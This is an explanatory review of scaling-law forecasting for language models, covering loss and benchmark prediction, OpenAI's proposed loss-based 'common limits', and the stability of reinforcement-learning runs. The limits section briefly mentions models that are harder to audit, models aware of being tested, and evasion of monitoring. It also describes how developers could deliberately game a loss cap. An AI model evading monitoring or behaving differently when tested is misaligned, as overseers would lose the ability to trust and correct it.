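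| Parameters | Compute (FLOPs) | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 1.4 × 10^19 | 0.7807 | 0.7859 | −0.66% |
| 35 million | 3.0 × 10^19 | 0.7732 | 0.7706 | +0.34% |
| 67 million | 5.7 × 10^19 | 0.7678 | 0.7675 | +0.04% |
| 126 million | 1.1 × 10^20 | 0.7633 | 0.7634 | −0.02% |
| 397 million | 3.4 × 10^20 | 0.7567 | 0.7583 | −0.22% |

The largest model used 113 times as much compute as any run in the fit. Every prediction was within 1%, but the loss fell by only 3.5% across the five models, although compute rose 24-fold. Tripling the compute between the last two models lowered the loss by 0.67%, so an error of 0.66% at that end of the range is equivalent to roughly a threefold difference in compute. The errors for the larger models were much smaller than this, which makes the result more convincing than the 1% limit suggests.

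The fit couldn't determine the irreducible loss, because any value from 0 to about 0.2 fit the data almost equally well. The forecasts succeeded anyway, presumably because laws with different irreducible losses still predict similar losses at 113 times the fitted compute. Their predictions would diverge at some larger compute, but this experiment doesn't show where.

The best balance between model size and data was also very different from that of language models. The best model size grew only as C^0.21, where C is compute, so most extra compute should go into more data. Uslu and colleagues hypothesize that this is because a particle carries less information than a word. The same forecasting method can be used in a new field, but its constants have to be fitted again.

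### Equally good fits with different forecasts

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, tested how much a forecast depends on which of several good fits the software returns. The standard procedure, from the Chinchilla paper, starts a search from each point on a grid of initial values and keeps the constants with the lowest fitting error. Mlodozeniec and Frei applied it to four published ladders, including Delphi, and looked for other constants that fitted the same runs at least as well. Then they extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in each ladder. The highest and lowest curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

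Some of this spread arises because the standard fits didn't search thoroughly enough, leaving errors 2% to 180% above the lowest possible value. Better fitting software would not remove all of it, because on an artificial ladder, two curves with fitting errors within 1% of the minimum still differed by a factor of 75 in compute.

They address this with a search that is guaranteed not to miss any near-optimal fit. They rewrite the formula so that raising any constant raises the predicted loss of every run in the data. Within a box of possible constants, the lowest values then give the lowest predicted loss for each run, and the highest values give the highest. If a measured loss lies outside that range, every choice of constants in the box must miss it by at least its distance from the range. The software discards boxes whose minimum error is too large compared with the best fit so far and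 splits the others into smaller ones. It can then report the full range of forecasts from all near-optimal fits instead of a single curve.

The extremes of that range aren't all equally believable. A developer can reasonably give little weight to a curve that fits the small runs well but has exponents nobody has seen in any larger ladder. Delphi's forecast was accurate even though its data allow very different curves, so either the team's choice of law supplied information that the small runs didn't, or the result was luck. The ArchSpace test that uses the least compute has the same problem, because it fits three constants, including the floor, to only five losses.

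Ordinary error bars understate this uncertainty. *Conformalized Scaling Laws* reports a simulation based on the Pythia models in which standard 95% confidence intervals contained the true losses only 61% of the time beyond the fitted range. The usual calculation assumes that the formula is correct and that the errors follow a bell curve, and both assumptions can fail in extrapolation.

### What an accurate forecast proves

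A single success is moderate evidence for a method. Suppose one method's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2% and another's have a standard deviation of 1%. If the errors follow a bell curve, the better method's forecast is within 0.2% of the true value 68% of the time, and the worse method's 16% of the time. One result like Delphi's therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the better method by about four, and three independent successes would multiply them by about 80. Delphi's seven large runs aren't independent tests, because they share a recipe, a dataset and a fitted curve.

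A forecast reported only after the result is known is weaker evidence than one registered in advance, even if everyone is honest. The analyst has to choose a formula, a set of test texts, which runs to exclude and how to treat the loss floor. Many curves are acceptable, so someone who already knows the result can easily settle on choices that lead to it. Companies also have less reason to publish a failed forecast than a successful one. The reported successes of GPT-4 and Beam may be genuine, but outsiders can't tell how many other forecasts their developers made.

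Li and Liu's reanalysis of Delphi has the same limitation, because the losses were already public when they chose their method. Their forecast for Marin's largest run is stronger evidence, although they settled the scoring rules only after the first two results were in. Uslu and colleagues fitted their law before training their large models, which is also better than a retrospective fit, but readers can't confirm that order without a public record.

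Registering a forecast works best when it fixes in advance the predicted value, the text used to measure the loss, the training recipe, and how restarts or data changes will be handled. The registration should also include a simple competing forecast, because an error of 1% means little when the loss hardly changes.

Even an accurate, properly registered forecast doesn't show that the training recipe is good, because a recipe that wastes the same share of compute at every size is just as predictable. A missed forecast is also ambiguous, because either the scaling law or the large run may be at fault. Comparing the large run's normalised loss curve with those of the smaller models can help show which. If the curve diverges from the others at a particular step, engineers have reason to look for a fault that began there.

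## From loss to benchmark scores and abilities, 2023 to 2026

Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss would not establish whether the programs it writes will run or its answers will be right. As models get larger, their loss falls steadily, but their benchmark scores often stay flat over a range of sizes and then rise quickly. In 2022 a group of researchers, most of them at Google, used the term "emergent" for abilities that larger models have, that small models lack, and that can't be predicted from the small models' scores. Researchers have since disagreed about how much of the sudden rise comes from the models and how much from the way they are scored.

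### Exact match, chance and wrong answers

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) attributed most of the jumps in benchmark scores to the scoring method. Many benchmarks use exact match, which gives credit only if every token of an answer is right. In the invented example below, answers are ten tokens long and the loss on each answer token halves with every tenfold increase in compute. If that loss is ℓ, the model picks the right token with probability e^(−ℓ) and all ten right tokens with probability e^(−10ℓ).

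| Relative compute | Loss per answer token (nats) | Tokens correct | Ten-token answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 10 | 0.500 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 0.250 | 78% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.125 | 88% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 0.063 | 94% | 54% |

Each step adds fewer correct tokens than the last but more correct answers. On a 100-question test, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero and the next would have about an even chance of scoring zero, so a developer with only those two models would have nothing to extrapolate.

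Schaeffer's team rescored GPT-3 models on arithmetic by counting the wrong tokens in each answer, and the sudden jump in performance became a gradual improvement. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice grade. The team could also make abilities in image networks look emergent by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

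That is convincing evidence that scoring can create a jump, but not that it creates every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models stayed at chance until their pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even with smooth scores. A smoother score also may not measure what users care about, since a program with one wrong token may not run.

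Multiple-choice tests have a different problem, because guessing among four options gives 25% on average. On a 500-question test, the standard error at that level is about 2 points, so a model whose true accuracy has risen to 27% is hard to tell from one that is guessing.

The score also depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.30 and the wrong ones 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20. It answers correctly, with a loss of 1.20 nats. A larger model gives the correct option 0.35 but one wrong option 0.45, so it answers incorrectly even though its loss is lower, at 1.05 nats. In 2024 Schaeffer's group studied this effect in five model families and twelve benchmarks. Accuracy is calculated from the probability of the correct answer in a series of steps, and each step weakened the relationship with scale. To forecast accuracy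 on such a test, developers would also need to know how probability shifts among particular wrong answers.

Loss can rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that when a model becomes more confident, its accuracy must rise by a matching amount for perplexity to rank it higher. On questions with two options, a model that is always 80% confident and right 80% of the time has a loss of 0.50 nats. One that is always 98% confident and right 84% of the time has a loss of 0.64 nats, because each wrong answer adds much more to its loss.

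### Forecasting in two steps

The usual way around these problems is to forecast a smooth measure first and convert it to accuracy afterwards. The smooth measure is typically the loss on the correct answer, which keeps improving while accuracy is still at chance. Developers fit it to compute, or to parameters and tokens, with the same kinds of formula as ordinary loss. Then they fit an S-shaped curve, a sigmoid, that turns the task loss ℓ into accuracy:

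accuracy = low + (high − low) / (1 + e^(k(ℓ − ℓ₀))).

Here "low" is the chance level, "high" is the ceiling, ℓ₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between them, and k is the steepness. With the invented values low = 25%, high = 95%, ℓ₀ = 0.8 and k = 10, the curve gives these results.

| Task loss (nats) | Accuracy | Effect of a 0.02-nat error in the loss forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 26% | 0.2 points |
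| 1.0 | 33% | 1.5 points |
| 0.8 | 60% | 3.5 points |
| 0.6 | 87% | 1.5 points |
| 0.4 | 94% | 0.2 points |

The same error in the first step causes 14 times as much error in the predicted accuracy in the middle of the curve as near either end. The table also shows why the second step is difficult. If all the small models have task losses above 1.0, their accuracies range only from 25% to 33% and contain little information about the curve's ceiling or steepness.

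Meta used this method to predict how its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model would score on ARC Challenge, a benchmark of hard school science questions. It fitted the first step to runs of up to 10^22 FLOPs. For the second step, it added the older Llama 2 models, whose scores reached the upper part of the curve. The final run used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, and Meta reported that the forecast was only slightly too low. The extrapolation was long, but this was a fairly easy test of the method because a model of that size gets nearly all the questions right. Its score is on the flat top of the sigmoid, where an error in the predicted loss barely changes the predicted score.

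Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported forecast errors in more detail in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. They used a ladder of small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, to forecast the scores of two larger open OLMo models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. The ladder took about 1% of the compute used for the two larger models. On four multiple-choice tasks, including MMLU, the forecasts for both models were within 2 points of the actual scores. On four others, the average error was 6.9 points. Scores on the tasks with larger errors also tended to vary more between checkpoints, so part of the error probably comes from noise in the benchmark, which a better formula couldn't remove.

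Marin applied the two steps to Delphi, forecasting MMLU, the programming problems in HumanEval and the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. As the smooth measure, it used the log-probability of each option for MMLU and bits per byte for the other two. Bits per byte is the loss on the reference answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. Every run in the fit used less than about 10^21 FLOPs, and below that level Delphi models score near chance on the benchmarks themselves, so Marin derived the sigmoid from models that other developers had trained.

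Using outside models supplies the missing data, but it assumes that loss and accuracy are related in the same way for models trained on different data. Such models may have the same loss on the correct answers but different accuracies, as the example with the tempting wrong option showed. Delphi's benchmark forecasts combine a scaling law for one training recipe with a relationship between loss and accuracy across many recipes, and the 0.2% error of its loss forecast applies only to the scaling law.

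### Fitting accuracy to compute

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that the intermediate step does more harm than good, because errors from the two fits compound. At Apple they ran 130 experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens, and fitted accuracy Q directly to compute:

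−log Q = A / C^α.

For multiple-choice tests, they first rescale the score to a value Q that is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect score. They estimate the chance level by averaging the scores of ten tiny models. The formula gives an S-shaped curve with only two constants. If −ln Q is 4.8 at 10^19 FLOPs and halves with each tenfold increase in compute, accuracy on a four-option test rises from 26% to 32%, 48%, 66% and then 81% at 10^23 FLOPs.

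OpenAI's formula for HumanEval had the same form, but it averaged the logarithms of the pass rates over individual problems. Krajewski and colleagues take the logarithm after averaging, so a problem that no model can solve doesn't make the result infinite.

They fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs and forecast runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. They compared it with a broken power law, a more flexible curve whose slope can change once. Here are the average errors for six of the twelve benchmarks and for all twelve.

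| Benchmark | Type of question | Simple law (points) | Broken power law (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | Science, multiple choice | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| HellaSwag | Everyday situations, multiple choice | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| TriviaQA | Facts, exact match | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| LAMBADA | Missing last word | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| GSM8K | Mathematics, exact match | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 1.7 | 2.9 |
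| All twelve | | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Each curve did better on six of the twelve benchmarks, so the simple law's advantage comes mostly from making fewer large errors. An extended version with separate terms for parameters and tokens had an average error of 1.8 points on larger runs and on runs with the most tokens per parameter. Another version forecast the chance of solving a programming problem in at least one of several attempts, with an average error of 2.8 points. Models trained with more compute benefited more from extra attempts.

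Like OpenAI's formula, the law has no constant to account for questions that are ambiguous or have a wrong answer key, although Krajewski and colleagues also propose a version with a lower ceiling.

### Tasks that don't follow a law

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing results for 46 tasks and found predictable scaling in only 18, or 39%. On the rest, scores got worse with scale, reversed direction, jumped suddenly, or showed too much noise or too little trend to extrapolate. Seemingly harmless choices also mattered. For example, changing the text used to measure validation loss could change which training dataset looked better.

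The data came from a 2024 study by Samir Gadre and colleagues, who had reported that average error over a group of tasks falls smoothly with loss. Both findings can be true, because averaging smooths out jumps in scores that happen at different points on different tasks, and Gadre's team had averaged only tasks on which small models already did clearly better than chance. A developer can use the average to get a rough idea of overall quality, but not to predict a particular ability.

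The Apple results conflict with this less than the paper titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues chose twelve popular benchmarks and excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance from each fit, while Lourie's team kept tasks on which most models still scored near chance. The Apple forecasts also extended less than sevenfold beyond the data, and a trend that holds over one order of magnitude may change over the next.

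The two studies differ on whether a developer should expect a new task to scale predictably before testing larger models on it. The Apple results suggest that it usually will once scores are clearly above chance, while Lourie's results suggest that it usually won't. Neither study covers the hardest case, in which every model the developer can afford to train scores zero.

Whether direct or two-step forecasts work better depends partly on the compute budget. All the runs that Marin used to fit Delphi scored near chance on the benchmarks, so a direct fit would have had almost no trend to fit. With runs of 10^21 to 10^22 FLOPs, like Apple's, accuracy follows a usable trend, and the extra step may only add error.

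### A trend across recipes

All these forecasts assume that the large model follows the same recipe as the small ones. In November 2026 OpenAI published a different kind of curve in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). It shows the loss of the company's base models, before any reinforcement learning, on a fixed set of code from its own codebase. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 nats per token and GPT-4 about 0.91, and by late 2026 the loss was below 0.8. Those losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 45% for the correct next token.

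In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the series, which covers 13 models, for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They left out an unreleased internal model and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year before that date and by 0.156 afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

OpenAI's chart plots loss against date. Between dates, the company changed its compute, data, architecture and optimiser settings all at once, so the trend isn't a scaling law, which would need a fixed recipe. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads the chart as proof that pretraining keeps improving, but would like to see the same data plotted against training compute. Without that plot, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much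 from better recipes. Extending the line means forecasting OpenAI's future research and spending as well as the behaviour of a neural network.

The distinction matters because recipes can improve a lot without more compute. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic revealed in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOPs. Outsiders had assumed much more. A law fitted to the 2025 recipe would have predicted a 2026 model's loss poorly, even with the right compute figure.

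### Possible reasons for the faster fall

One explanation is that several delayed improvements arrived together. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems by then, it could apply the accumulated research and quickly use computing capacity it had already built. The loss would then fall steeply for a while before the decline slowed. The timing fits well, but gw offers this as the explanation others need to beat, not as an established fact.

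The faster fall could instead reflect a lasting speed-up in research, in which case the new slope might continue or steepen. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes the data as further evidence that progress is accelerating. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because both imply a steep fall in 2026 and there are only a few months of data after the break.

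Some of the change may also come from the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. If a new tokeniser splits the same text into 10% fewer tokens and the model predicts the whole text equally well, a loss of 0.90 nats per token rises to 1.00, which is a bigger change than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

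A change of tokeniser in 2024 could therefore have hidden real progress and made the earlier line look too flat. It couldn't explain why the loss fell during 2026 unless the tokeniser changed again. The training data may matter more, because the test text is code. A larger share of code in the training mixture would lower this loss even if the model predicted other text no better.

The ratio of seven is uncertain too. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as about four to ten, depending on how the analyst fits the trend. Anthropic's losses, which it published on 4 December, also seem to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. METR thinks this is partly because OpenAI's curve was unusually flat beforehand. The heights of the two curves aren't comparable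 because each company uses its own test text.

### Why capability scores didn't jump as well

Techkoll reports that METR found no break matching the sevenfold change in the slope of the loss, either in its own capability index or in Epoch AI's. Each index combines many benchmarks into one number and should show such a break if loss determined ability. To explain its absence, three METR researchers proposed on 5 December that models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use a long series of output tokens, for instance by reasoning through a problem before answering. Improving the second skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss stays nearly constant. METR describes this as a hypothesis from unfinished work.

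Figures from Anthropic make it plausible. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, and Faisal gives the numbers.

| Model | Pretraining loss (nats) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
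| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards. Both scored far above GPT-4o, although the three models' losses differ by at most 0.002 nats. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss as each other and scored 130, 133 and 140.

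Loss is still informative about the scores in this table. Neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o had o1's kind of reasoning training, yet GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher. Kaplan thinks loss sets an approximate lower limit on what a model can do, but no upper limit.

### Loss as a basis for shared limits

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the series to support the proposal that most methods in modern AI draw on an intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a model to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of text. Prediction and compression are exactly equivalent in information theory. A token to which the model assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so a model with a loss of 0.9 nats could store the test code in about 1.3 bits per token. If new abilities come mainly from better compression, developers can use loss as a common scale, however much of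 the research they automate.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, along with models that are harder to audit and more often aware that they are being tested. The proposed "common limits" would be based on loss and other measurements, and developers would promise not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning.

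The proposal doesn't forecast what a model will be able to do at the limit. Pachocki writes of the coming abilities, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's loss axis, as thezvi reports. The benchmark methods above don't provide such a forecast, because they convert a loss into a score on a test that already exists, usually with the help of models that can already do part of it. A limit at 0.70 nats would therefore be based on the general pattern that lower losses bring new abilities, without a specific prediction to check.

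Loss per token is not directly comparable between companies that use different tokenisers. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's tokeniser produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any limit on loss per token. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this would be easy. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes, as Marin did for Delphi's generated answers, would remove the problem, but the companies would also have to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on.

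In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the data and released Anthropic's own curve in return. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, the most basic drawback is that pretraining loss doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

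Developers could also very easily make the number worse on purpose. For example, doubling all of a model's output logits leaves its top prediction at every position unchanged but would normally raise its loss, because the model becomes overconfident. Auditors could catch a trick that crude, but a change to the training recipe would be harder to detect. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy but thinks most other plausible measures would be even easier to game.

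Kaplan still worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of unintended behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage, and according to 凤凰网 it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would track loss alongside a model's overall ability after all training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. External auditors working inside the companies would check the measurements.

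Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much models could still improve under a cap on loss. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same base-model loss, scores on Epoch AI's index rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether loss was measured on code, web pages or a mixture. If closed models behave the same way, a cap on loss would at best roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov isn't sure they do, especially since a cap would leave companies with only post-training and extra computation at answer time as ways to improve their models.

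## Extrapolating reinforcement learning runs, 2025 to 2026

Much of the ability that pretraining loss doesn't measure comes from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers software can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers. The model writes several answers to each problem, and a program grades them. Training then makes the tokens of better-than-average answers more likely and those of worse-than-average answers less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are right and a right answer earns one point, the average is 0.25, so each right answer gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every weight is zero and the problem doesn't change the model.

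Pretraining text is fixed in advance, but in reinforcement learning the model generates its own data, so any change in the model also changes the data it learns from next. Researchers usually measure performance by the pass rate, which can't exceed 1. The scaling laws for pretraining loss don't describe the pass rate, so researchers have had to look for a new curve.

### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed a sigmoid for a fixed model and a fixed set of problems:

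R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 2, the model has made 20% of the gain at half of C_mid and 80% at twice C_mid.

The experiments, most of them at Meta, took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mainly on a model with 8 billion parameters. Every 100 steps, the team measured the pass rate on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems, sampling 16 answers to each. The team first tested individual changes for about 4,000 GPU-hours, then combined the best ones in a recipe called ScaleRL and reversed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. In three repeats of ScaleRL, the fitted ceiling varied by at most 0.015, so the team treated differences below 0.02 as noise.

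Some choices raised the ceiling. Calculating the output layer in 32-bit precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of the recipe, and replacing DAPO, a widely used loss function, with either of two newer ones also raised it substantially. Other choices mostly changed the speed, including how the software averages the loss over tokens and answers, how it normalises the weights of answers, and the order of the problems. But when the team removed 32-bit precision or restored DAPO in the finished recipe, the ceiling stayed within the 0.02 margin, so the effect of a choice may depend on how robust the rest of the recipe is.

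Larger batches, longer answers and larger models all raised the ceiling.

| Run | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, batch size 768 | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Batch size 2,048 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Llama 4 Scout, a larger sparse model | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

Short tests can lead researchers to reject the better setting. Based on these constants, a run with the standard batch makes 70% of its gain in the first 4,000 GPU-hours, while a run with the larger batch makes only 15% of its own.

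The longest run used the larger batch and lasted 100,000 GPU-hours, the same number DeepSeek had used, on older chips, for the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the rest of the run followed it closely. This test was easier than it sounds, because the fitted curve had by then covered 93% of the distance to its ceiling, leaving a rise of at most 0.03 in the second half. A forecast of no change would have been nearly as good. The run's stability is at least as impressive as the forecast, since a recipe based on GRPO, the algorithm behind R1-Zero, became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours.

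### Estimating the ceiling early

When C is far below C_mid, the sigmoid is approximately

R − R₀ ≈ (A − R₀) × (C/C_mid)^B.

The early data therefore determine only the ratio (A − R₀)/C_mid^B, so a high ceiling with a large C_mid can produce the same early curve as a lower ceiling with a smaller C_mid. The invented example below has a starting pass rate of 0.2 and a B of 1.7. C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours for the lower ceiling and about 12,700 for the higher one.

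| GPU-hours | Pass rate, ceiling 0.6 | Pass rate, ceiling 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.208 | 0.208 |
| 3,000 | 0.246 | 0.248 |
| 5,000 | 0.294 | 0.302 |
| 10,000 | 0.400 | 0.440 |
| 100,000 | 0.592 | 0.783 |

After 5,000 GPU-hours the two curves differ by less than 0.01, which variation between runs could easily hide, but by the end they differ by 0.19.

The predicted ceiling also depends on the choice of formula. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law with a ceiling to the first half of their longest run. When they left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, the fitted ceiling was 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem. It fell to 0.74 when they left out the first 5,000. The sigmoid gave 0.645 in both cases.

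Other researchers leave out the ceiling and fit a straight line to the pass rate against the logarithm of compute. The line must eventually fail, because a pass rate can't exceed 1, but it approximates the middle of a sigmoid well. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both curves to the first 200 steps of two runs on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The fits were hardly distinguishable, so they gave little indication of which curve would better predict the later steps. The researchers then continued both runs to step 350, nearly twice the compute. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that also included programming problems levelled off as the sigmoid had predicted.

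### Different probabilities from the same weights

Reinforcement learning also has a source of instability that pretraining lacks. Developers generate answers with software built for speed and calculate updates with separate training software. Both programs load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders and sometimes use different number formats, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The basic update formula is valid only if the model being updated also produced the answers, as *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

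The importance ratio measures the discrepancy for a token y:

ρ = p_train(y) / p_gen(y).

Suppose the generating software gives a token a probability of 0.02 and the training software gives it 0.01. The token then appears twice as often as the training software's probabilities imply, so it has twice the influence it should. Multiplying its contribution by ρ = 0.5 corrects this. Real gaps are usually much smaller, but they multiply across an answer, which may contain thousands of tokens. If ρ is 1.001 at each of 10,000 tokens, the ratio for the whole answer is 1.001^10,000, or about 22,000. If the errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, the ratio would typically change by only about 10%.

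The discrepancy can also interfere with the limit on how far each update may move the model. GRPO and similar algorithms divide a token's new probability by its old one, and typically stop rewarding an increase once this ratio passes a limit such as 1.2. *AReaL-TIK* (2026) points out that the ratio should be exactly 1 before the first update. But if the generating software gives an old probability of 0.010 and the training software calculates 0.013, the ratio starts at 1.3 although the model hasn't changed, and the algorithm ignores a token it should reinforce. Recalculating the old probability with the training software fixes this but requires another pass through the network.

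That still leaves answers that came from slightly different probabilities. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore separates the two effects:

p_new / p_gen = (p_new / p_old) × (p_old / p_gen),

where p_new and p_old come from the training software. The first factor measures learning and the second measures the discrepancy between the programs. The usual limit on updates applies only to the first.

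### Precision, exact agreement and truncation

Matching the precision of the two programs is the simplest remedy. The Meta experiments did this for the output layer, where the discrepancy was largest, by using 32-bit precision, which explains how a numerical detail could add 0.09 to the ceiling. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) attributes the mismatch to the BF16 format, whose rounding errors build up as the model generates text. According to *FP8-RL* (2026), using FP16 in both programs substantially reduces the divergence. FP16 has three more mantissa bits than BF16, so its rounding steps are eight times finer, though it covers a much narrower range of values.

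A stricter remedy is to make the generating and training programs agree exactly. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a system in which both use the same attention code and matrix code whose results don't depend on how many requests share a batch. The generating program also rescores each finished answer in one pass, as the training program does. In supported configurations, their probabilities are identical. In a documented run on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, however, the reward curve only matched that of the ordinary system, and generating the answers took longer. Exact agreement therefore seems more useful for guarding against collapse than for speeding up learning.

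Some discrepancy remains because developers let the generating software keep using old weights while training moves ahead, which keeps all the chips busy. In ScaleRL, training can be up to eight steps ahead. The weights may even change while the model is partway through an answer.

Truncated corrections limit the harm from the discrepancy without removing it. Applying ρ in full removes the bias but lets a few extreme ratios dominate the update. With a cap of 5, a token with a ratio of 50 gets a weight of only 5, which adds some bias but greatly reduces noise. CISPO, the loss function in ScaleRL, caps ratios in this way, and Khatri and colleagues found no significant difference between caps of 4, 5 and 8. DAPO was far more sensitive, and changing its upper limit changed the performance ceiling. In experiments reported in *Beyond Precision* (2026), truncated corrections sometimes only prolonged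 the stable period, and training could still collapse. *Beyond Precision* proposes a learning-rate schedule to solve this.

### A long climb with restarts

Microsoft AI reports that MAI-Thinking-1 kept improving over many thousands of steps of reinforcement learning, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of training. Early in the project, small discrepancies between the program that generated the model's answers and the program that updated its weights sometimes accumulated until the model's performance collapsed. Going back to a checkpoint from before the collapse often didn't help, because the weights had already been damaged many steps earlier. The engineers instead collected about a million of the model's own successful solutions, fine-tuned a fresh base model on them and resumed reinforcement learning from there.

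Collapses became rarer as Microsoft AI improved the algorithm and infrastructure. The team used BF16 in both the training and generating software, which gave smaller discrepancies between them than the lower-precision formats it tried. In the mixture-of-experts layers, the training software reused the experts that the generating software had chosen for each token. The generating software sampled only from the most likely tokens, which together held 97% of the probability. The training software had to exclude the same unlikely tokens, because training could diverge within a few steps if it still counted them. The team also capped probability ratios at 50, which made gradient spikes less frequent.

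During this long improvement, the engineers switched to newer base models and raised the maximum answer length from 8,000 tokens to 128,000, so the gains did not come from a single run with a fixed recipe. They show that reinforcement learning can keep improving results for a long time, but not whether anyone could have predicted the final score from the early steps.

### Further along one run, or to a larger model

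Most published forecasts extend a single run. Khatri and colleagues forecast this way and left laws that span model sizes to future work. They fitted their curve for Scout to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of Scout's own run, so they needed a substantial run on the large model before they could forecast anything about it. Cheng and colleagues found such extrapolations reliable on mathematics but less reliable on programming and planning. Training on the same mathematics problems also shifted the performance of a Qwen model and a Gemma model in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics.

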